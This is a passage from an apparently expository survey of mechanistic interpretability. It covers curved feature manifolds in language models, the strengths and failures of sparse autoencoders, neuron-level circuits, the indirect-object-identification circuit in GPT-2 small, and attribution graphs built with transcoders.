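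The curve's shape also makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width. If both lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, an attention head can rotate the count by 10 degrees before taking the dot product with the width, and the result is largest when exactly 5 characters remain, whatever the width. If both lay on a line, their product would keep growing as the count increased. Gurnee and colleagues found several attention heads that rotate the real curve, each by a different amount. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but together the heads cover the whole range. Later, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. This boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 91%.

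Ablating the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with that for other counts. Making this replacement only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They then designed an illusion based on how some of the counting heads work. These heads attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols.

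The same curve can also be described with dictionary features. Ten features are active over overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters, and combining the two or three that are active closely recovers the count. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent, but say the feature description carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks a simple rotation into many small interactions. They still needed the features first. Their earlier attempts with probes alone had made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports position features with similar hill-shaped ranges in openly available models.

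### Codes that use length instead of direction

Recurrent networks, an older design, read a sequence one token at a time and store it in a single vector that is updated at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, distinguished positions by the magnitude of what they stored, in layers like those of an onion, rather than giving each token its own linear subspace as the researchers had first expected.

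A one-dimensional example shows why this is not linear. Suppose a network represents token A as +1 and token B as −1, and stores the first token in a sequence at full size and the second at a tenth of that size.

| Sequence | Stored value |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B, A | −0.9 |
| B, B | −1.1 |

The sign of the stored value gives the first token. Subtracting that token's value leaves 0.1 or −0.1, whose sign gives the second. But no linear probe can read the second token directly, because as the stored value falls, the second token changes from A to B, back to A, then to B. Standard causal tests would also have trouble because, as Csordás and colleagues point out, they usually edit linear subspaces, and the layers of the onion do not occupy separate ones.

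Larger networks, with 128 to 1,024 hidden units, did learn a linear subspace for each position. Networks may therefore learn the onion representation only when they have few hidden units, and nobody has shown that large language models need it.

### Whether curves refute the linear hypothesis

Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that an activation is a sum of a few features. Circular and helical features contradict the first claim, and therefore the strong form of the hypothesis, but they are consistent with the second.

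Olah replied in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that linearity means that features combine by addition and that a longer vector means the feature is more strongly present. Neither condition limits a feature to one dimension. A model can add the point for Monday to the vector for French, and it can make "Monday" stronger or weaker by moving the point along its radius. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense.

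Some evidence suggests that models use the radius this way. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activations moved inwards along the radius of one of the days. At an even split, they were on average 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

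The onion code is a counterexample even to Olah's broader version. In the toy example, multiplying the 0.1 by ten turns a second-position A into a first-position A, so scaling the vector changes what it represents as well as how strongly it represents it. The small recurrent networks are therefore stronger evidence against linearity than the circles, though they are less relevant to the models people use.

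The broader version is harder to test. Any set of activations fits into a subspace with enough dimensions, so a researcher could call almost anything a multi-dimensional linear feature. Irreducibility is meant to prevent this, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, without reference to interventions, and that real features satisfy it only to a degree. Each point on a circle is also still the sum of an x part and a y part, but they deny that x and y are the right units. Adding up vectors can't settle that question, just as it couldn't settle the choice between the two descriptions of the XOR network.

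### Mixtures of manifolds, and how sparse autoencoders divide them

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) turned the broader version into a formal model, the additive mixture of manifolds. An activation is a sum

h = m1 + m2 + m3 + …

in which each m is a point on its own curve or surface, and only a few of the many available curves contribute at once. If every curve is a straight ray, each m is a strength times a fixed direction, and the formula becomes the sum of feature directions that Elhage and colleagues proposed. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks obey the model. They use it to work out what a sparse autoencoder would do if they did.

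An autoencoder *captures* a manifold if one small group of dictionary entries can reconstruct every point on it, and the group is no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. It *tiles* the manifold if different entries cover different regions. Tiling ranges from *shattering*, where the regions hardly overlap, to *dilution*, where many redundant entries overlap and no small group is enough.

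The circle of days shows why capture is difficult. A sparse autoencoder could capture it with two entries, one for each coordinate, plus a constant offset. Strengths cannot be negative, so each entry's strength would be its coordinate plus 1. Both entries would then be on for every day, whereas seven detectors, one for each day, would need only one entry on at a time. The training objective favours having few entries on, and Engels and colleagues had already argued that this preference pushes autoencoders towards using many entries for one circle.

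Bhalla and colleagues first tested autoencoders on synthetic data made by adding together points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when they could use about four entries at a time. They shattered the shapes when they could use fewer entries and diluted them when they could use more.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction of a manifold improved as they allowed more entries, and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. They classed this as dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some entries for the last digit, which were active for every tenth year, and others for the decade. The reconstruction preserved the geometry, but no single entry showed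 it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with one entry is often unreliable (it pushes the activation off the curve) and why dictionaries differ between training runs.

To reassemble the manifolds, they grouped dictionary entries that tend to switch on together or exclude each other. In a comparison on colours, days and temperature, this separated the manifolds well, while grouping entries by similar direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not. On the full dictionary, their method recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still call it a workaround, because entries that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

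### A ring or seven points

Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model from one concept's average activation to another's, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the output words changed smoothly along the way, as they did for colours and temperatures. The researchers took this as evidence that the curves influence the model's behaviour. Engels and colleagues had found another hint of continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

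Gupta and colleagues dispute that the points between the days on the ring mean anything. They steered Llama-3.1-8B around the ring in equal steps. At layer 28, close to the output, the model's behaviour changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2, where the rest of the network still had to process the edit, behaviour changed in jumps, shifting little near each day and rapidly between days. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. Smooth steering near the output can therefore be poor evidence of what the network represents in earlier layers.

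They reproduced the shift with the time of day, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as the time of day did. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the ring. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate clusters once the researchers removed the shift that the preceding words gave to all seven days alike.

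If Gupta and colleagues are right, the seven detectors match what the model distinguishes more closely than a smooth circle does. Some of their evidence is indirect. They assume that a network responds weakly to small changes around activations it normally produces, and they say that how reliable this sign is needs further work. They also chose a concept with only seven values and left continuous ones, such as colour, for later.

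The disagreement affects whether "manifold" is the right word. In mathematics, a one-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like a piece of a line around each of its points, so seven isolated points do not qualify. Researchers usually compute an average activation for each value and fit a smooth curve through the averages, so the parts of the curve between the averages come from the fitting. Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". The case for continuity is better for the character-count curve, although it also joins averages for whole numbers. Probes for the count are typically off by about five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts overlap, whereas those for neighbouring days do not.

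## Dictionaries of features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons had proved hard to interpret. Neurons are the obvious unit to start with, since they are part of the architecture and can be identified without fitting anything, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in a vision network that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a count for GPT-2, in which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

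Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a layer that stores more features than it has neurons has to spread them over shared neurons. But it isn't the only cause. Bricken and colleagues trained models whose activations were too sparse for superposition, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this using the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose a text is equally likely to be of type A, B, C or D, and each type has its own next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two meanings. Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to train language models whose neurons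 each had one meaning, and looked for better units in existing models instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Barez and colleagues trace the sparse kind back to sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural images in 1996. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and save the activations h from one layer. For each activation, the autoencoder computes

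z = ReLU(hW + b)

ĥ = zD + c

The matrix W, called the encoder, turns the activation into a list z of strengths, one for each dictionary feature. Each row of the matrix D, called the decoder, is the direction of one feature, usually with length 1. The vector ĥ is the reconstruction, and b and c are biases. The list z is normally much longer than h, often 16 to 64 times as long. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to reduce

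loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + z3 + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could reconstruct each activation in infinitely many ways. Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find.

In a small example, the encoder and decoder both use the three vectors 120 degrees apart that can store three features in a plane, with no biases and λ = 0.1. For the activation (1, 0), z is (1, 0, 0), the reconstruction is exact and the loss is 0.1. If the first and second features are both on, interference halves both strengths. The reconstruction is then half as long as it should be, giving a squared error of 0.25 and a loss of 0.35. So a dictionary can contain exactly the right directions and still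 reconstruct poorly when several features are on.

The penalty also makes the strengths too small. For the activation (1, 0), a strength of 0.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 1. Newer sparse autoencoders control sparsity in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest strengths for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns the threshold at which a feature switches on.

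To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages around the tokens where it is strongest. They also check which next tokens it makes more likely, and change its strength to see how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues required these effects to fit the inputs that activate the feature. This is a real test because the autoencoder learns only from the activations, not from what the model does with them.

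### The first dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable, and that several features had specific causal roles but no corresponding neuron. They deliberately chose a fairly weak algorithm because a stronger one might recover features that the model itself could not extract from its activations. They also looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, comparable to test loss for most networks, but found none that satisfied them.

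In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers held its strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature's direction affects the output in the way its label suggests. But Braun found that steering can also succeed with vectors that point in different directions, so the experiment did not show that the model uses this feature as a unit.

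Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of such features or are only conveniently described by them. They leaned towards the first view because similar features turned up in different models.

### Splitting and absorption

The features in a dictionary depend on its size, which the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, this feature split into three, one each for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Both dictionaries describe the text correctly. The loss function favours such splits. Suppose the activation is (1, 0.3) for letters in base64 text and (1, −0.3) for digits. A single feature along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each. Two features, one along each activation, leave no error, and only one is on at a time. With λ = 0.1, the loss falls from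 0.19 to about 0.10.

Absorption makes a feature's label misleading. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recount an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which a feature for words that start with L coexists with a feature for the token "lion". Suppose (1, 0) stands for the first letter and (0, 1) for everything else about lions, so that "lamp" has the activation (1, 0) and "lion" has (1, 1). With one feature along each axis, "lion" needs both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. If the second feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct "lion" by itself at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The feature for L is then on for "lamp" and off for "lion". Anyone who trusted its label would conclude that the model had not represented the first letter of "lion", although the activation contains that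 information.

Both effects arise because sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct their input accurately with few features. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) treat this as a general tension in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, because autoencoders that meet both goals often fail to learn features with a single meaning.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

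"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether dictionaries were complete by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes. It used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google. If adding a feature from the larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the model's activations, the smaller dictionary had missed something. If it made the reconstruction worse, the two dictionaries overlapped there, and the researchers could swap the corresponding features instead. The larger dictionaries contained many features of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete as well as coarser.

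Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes to illustrate how this could happen. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape using two features at a time, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", uses only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no additional information.

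To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that they interpreted as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries. They concluded that training ever larger autoencoders is unlikely to yield canonical units, and were uncertain whether such units exist. They advised researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task. The second autoencoder works only on directions, so it shows that "Einstein" can be divided, but not whether the model's later layers use the parts separately.

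A core of features can still recur across sizes, as Peng and colleagues found, while the larger dictionaries keep adding new features and combinations.

### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose kept the size fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When they used nine seeds on the small model, about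 35% of the features in a dictionary still appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well (0.865 out of 1). Its closest available partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss meaningful features, although shared features were easier to interpret on average.

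The effect of the random seed depends on the method. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the original ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU autoencoders with the sparsity penalty agree more across seeds than TopK ones. Longer training increased agreement, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space instead of a list of the features that the model uses.

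*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives a more favourable reading. Across the models, layers and types of autoencoder it compares, the features that recur between seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others contribute little individually and respond mostly to rare surface forms, but they lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. Two runs can find the same plane but represent it with different axes, much as two sets of day detectors could divide the same circle at different points. On this account, the individual directions depend on the autoencoder's training run, even though the subspace containing them is a property of the model.

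### Random networks and random dictionaries

If dictionary features reflect what a model has learned, an untrained model should yield worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights, some of which kept the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word was repeated.

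Each feature's score came from an automatic test. A language model wrote a label for the feature from example passages, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. In the larger models, features from random and trained networks often received similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

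Random layers can preserve much of the structure of the words they receive, because multiplying a sparse sum of directions by any matrix gives another sparse sum. The features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders find more in a trained network than in a random one.

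Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and let the autoencoder learn the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder directions. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or above. They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B.

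| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading known concepts from few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline, which lost only about 6% in reconstruction, is less random than its description suggests. A random direction starts almost at right angles to any given feature, but it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. In the other two baselines, half of the autoencoder still learns freely. The comparison is therefore better evidence against the measures than against the dictionaries.

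Their test on artificial data examines the method more directly, and it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when most of its directions are wrong. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK reconstructed about two thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, whereas TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the three other designs found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

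Better training algorithms may help sparse autoencoders recover features. Chen et al. (2026) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that their training method recovers every monosemantic feature if the data follow a particular statistical model. The practical version of the method outperformed others on language models of up to 2 billion parameters, but these results don't establish whether real activations fit that statistical model.

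### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

Part of the disagreement is about what autoencoders are supposed to find. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit is monosemantic. The criteria are related, but a unit can meet one and fail another, as the "Einstein" feature does.

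| Criterion | The "Einstein" feature |
|---|---|
| It is active on a coherent set of inputs | Passes if the passages that activate it are all about Einstein |
| It reliably detects one concept | Requires a count of the mentions of Einstein on which it stays off, since another feature may have absorbed some |
| A short description covers its behaviour | Passes if the one-word label predicts when it is active |
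| It plays a single causal role | Requires interventions, because later layers might read "scientist" and "Germany" separately |
| It cannot be split into smaller parts | Fails, because the second autoencoder splits it |

According to the paper, a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

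The second condition is weaker than the last criterion in the table, and the "Einstein" feature could meet it. Splitting the feature may add nothing to an explanation of why a model continues "Albert" with "Einstein", but the "Germany" part may explain better than the whole feature why the model names Germany as his birthplace. The condition makes the definition more precise, but whether a feature counts as monosemantic then depends partly on what is being explained.

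Work by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues showed that label scores can be high for random networks and partly random dictionaries. Under this definition's condition about causes, even a perfect label score would be only indirect evidence, because it doesn't measure what the model does with the feature.

### New standards for a dictionary

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, argue that networks do have basic units and that researchers can recognise them by their stability. They call a dictionary stable if its vectors overlap so little that no combination of them can be mistaken for another, which is different from agreement between seeds. They measure overlap with an inner product fitted to the model's activations. If at most K features are on at once, the dictionary is stable when the overlap between any two vectors is less than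 1/(2K − 1). This limit is 1/3 for two active features and about 0.01 for 50. The stability score measures how much of the dictionary meets the condition.

Neurons reconstruct activations perfectly but score low on stability. Hu and colleagues proposed an autoencoder with learned thresholds for both positive and negative strengths. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored 97% on reconstruction and 99.8% on stability, compared with 89% and 39% for TopK. More stable features also tended to be more monosemantic.

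The condition guarantees that an activation has only one sparse description in a given dictionary. But a different dictionary could meet the condition equally well, which is the problem the experiments with seeds raised. The best method also depends on the measure. TopK recovered known directions in artificial data better than three other designs, but its results were less consistent between seeds than ReLU's, and it had some of the lowest stability scores.

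Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, think that researchers should judge a dictionary as a whole. It should contain no duplicates, leave no concept out, give each feature one meaning, have no features that are never on, and use only a few features per input. They object mainly that existing scores weight all features equally, although some features matter much more than others. In the hundreds of autoencoders they examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied a median of 7.8% of the total feature strength on an input, and over 30% in some cases. The features with the largest shares were harder to interpret and more often redundant. An average over the whole dictionary can hide these problems, even though they affect the features that researchers are most likely to meet when they trace what a model computed.

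Rare features cause the opposite problem. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text would probably mention neither, so a label that covered only Socrates would pass a test on that sample.

### The case for returning to neurons

Because dictionaries have these problems, some researchers have reconsidered neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those studies usually used the output of the MLP, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the values just before that matrix, where the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This is where Olah expected features to line up with single units.

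They tested the idea on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with pairs such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set all others to their average values. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of it. They needed a similar number of dictionary features when they used a published set of autoencoders.

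Neurons also have practical advantages. They require no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and are available at every stage of the model's own training. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists other cases in which a few neurons account for a behaviour, such as detecting ranges of numbers in arithmetic or regulating how confident a prediction is. Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons are another such case.

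Arora and colleagues showed that few neurons matter for agreement, but those neurons may not be monosemantic, since they may serve unrelated functions in other texts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compares neurons with dictionary features on factual knowledge and finds that the features separate the facts they belong to from other facts more clearly. Neurons may therefore be good enough for explaining one behaviour on a fixed set of prompts, but a label meant to hold for any text needs a unit that keeps its meaning across texts.

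## Circuits: definition, tests and worked examples

The 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement show where a model computes the answer. To explain how, researchers also need to know what each part does and how the parts affect each other, and a circuit is a claim about both. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are the terms the model computes, such as the output of a neuron or an attention head, and whose edges are the ways one term feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. It explains that behaviour only if it includes a path from the input to the output and comes with an account of what each part along the path does.

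Researchers learn less from a direction than from a circuit. With the refusal direction, they can read and change whether a model will refuse, but they can't see how earlier layers detect that a request is harmful or how later layers produce the refusal. In the XOR network, the direction (0, 1) gives AND, while the circuit also shows how the network computes AND and uses it to lower the output.

Directions can also be nodes in a circuit, as in the "Circuits" programme of 2020. Wang and colleagues instead used attention heads, which are part of the architecture. Mueller and colleagues point out that finding directions usually requires an additional tool, such as a probe or an autoencoder. Any errors in that tool carry over into the circuit.

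### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the missing word is "Mary". Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the correct name's score before the softmax minus the wrong name's, averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

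A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out a version of this procedure and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information at the second "John" to signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
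| Duplicate token heads | Send the same signal by attending directly from the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the last word, where it stops the name movers attending to "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" from the last word and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the scores of the names they attend to |
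| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if researchers ablate the name movers |

The researchers found these heads by path patching, working backwards from the output to the input. They ran the model on the original sentence but, along chosen paths only, replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Patching the direct paths to the output revealed three heads that raised the logit difference (the name movers) and two that lowered it. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries then revealed the four S-inhibition heads.

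They also tested whether the heads did what their labels suggest. When they passed a name through a name mover's matrices, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Further tests showed that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from both the word "John" and the position where it first occurred, but position matters more. Altering only the position information from the induction and duplicate token heads lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect of that patching. The heads therefore mainly pass along a pointer to the name, much as a program can pass a memory address instead of the data stored there.

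### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test how well a circuit works by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. This average preserves the sentence's grammar but not the fact that one name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to work out. An average over the original sentences would have preserved that fact.

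They then applied three tests. The first, faithfulness, measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues report that it achieves 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness, but after the researcher removes it, the model will still do the task using the other. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after researchers remove any set of the circuit's parts from both.

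There were too many combinations of heads for Wang and colleagues to test them all. When they removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at once, the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the largest gap between the two, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The sets that produced these large gaps combined heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret.

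A circuit is minimal if, for each part, there is some set of other parts whose removal makes the circuit depend on that part. Every part passed this test, but for some parts, removal changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The researchers compared their circuit with a simpler version that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler version's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it looked more faithful than the full circuit. However, the researchers could easily show it was incomplete by removing random sets of heads.

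Understanding the circuit also helped the researchers make the model fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then wrongly gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with under 1% before. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model made this mistake only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, even though ablating all the MLPs after the first layer together left the model unable to do the task.

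### Backup heads and the choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name. They picked out the eight with the largest effect. Four already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the others behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

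This compensation is called self-repair, and because of it, ablating an important part may change little. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that later layers also compensate for ablated attention layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

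Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers carry out the ablation. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared ways of testing circuits and found that seemingly minor changes in method could alter the scores considerably. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

Test results also depend on the output measure, so a circuit could match the model on one measure and not another. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an additional mention of "John" raised the logit difference only from 3.55 to 3.64, while the probability of "Mary" rose from 49% to 59%. The logit difference compares only the two names, but the probability also depends on the scores of all other tokens.

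### Attribution graphs

Dictionary features are smaller units than attention heads, but a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activation at one point in the model. It does not show how an MLP turns one set of features into the next. Researchers use a transcoder for that. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but they train its output, zD + c, to match the MLP's output for h rather than h itself. Each feature therefore has one direction that it reads before the MLP and another that it writes afterwards. In *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. The resulting *replacement model* keeps the original attention heads.

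An attribution graph shows how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Researchers calculate it by holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The effect of one feature on another's input is then a product. If a feature has strength 2, and the dot product of its writing direction with a later feature's reading direction is 0.3, it adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the later feature's input. If it acts instead through an attention head that gives its position a weight of 0.5 and otherwise copies the vector unchanged, it adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

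The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the possible output tokens and the errors, which are the parts of each MLP's output that the transcoder did not reconstruct. Researchers usually simplify the graph by removing weak nodes and grouping features with similar roles into "supernodes".

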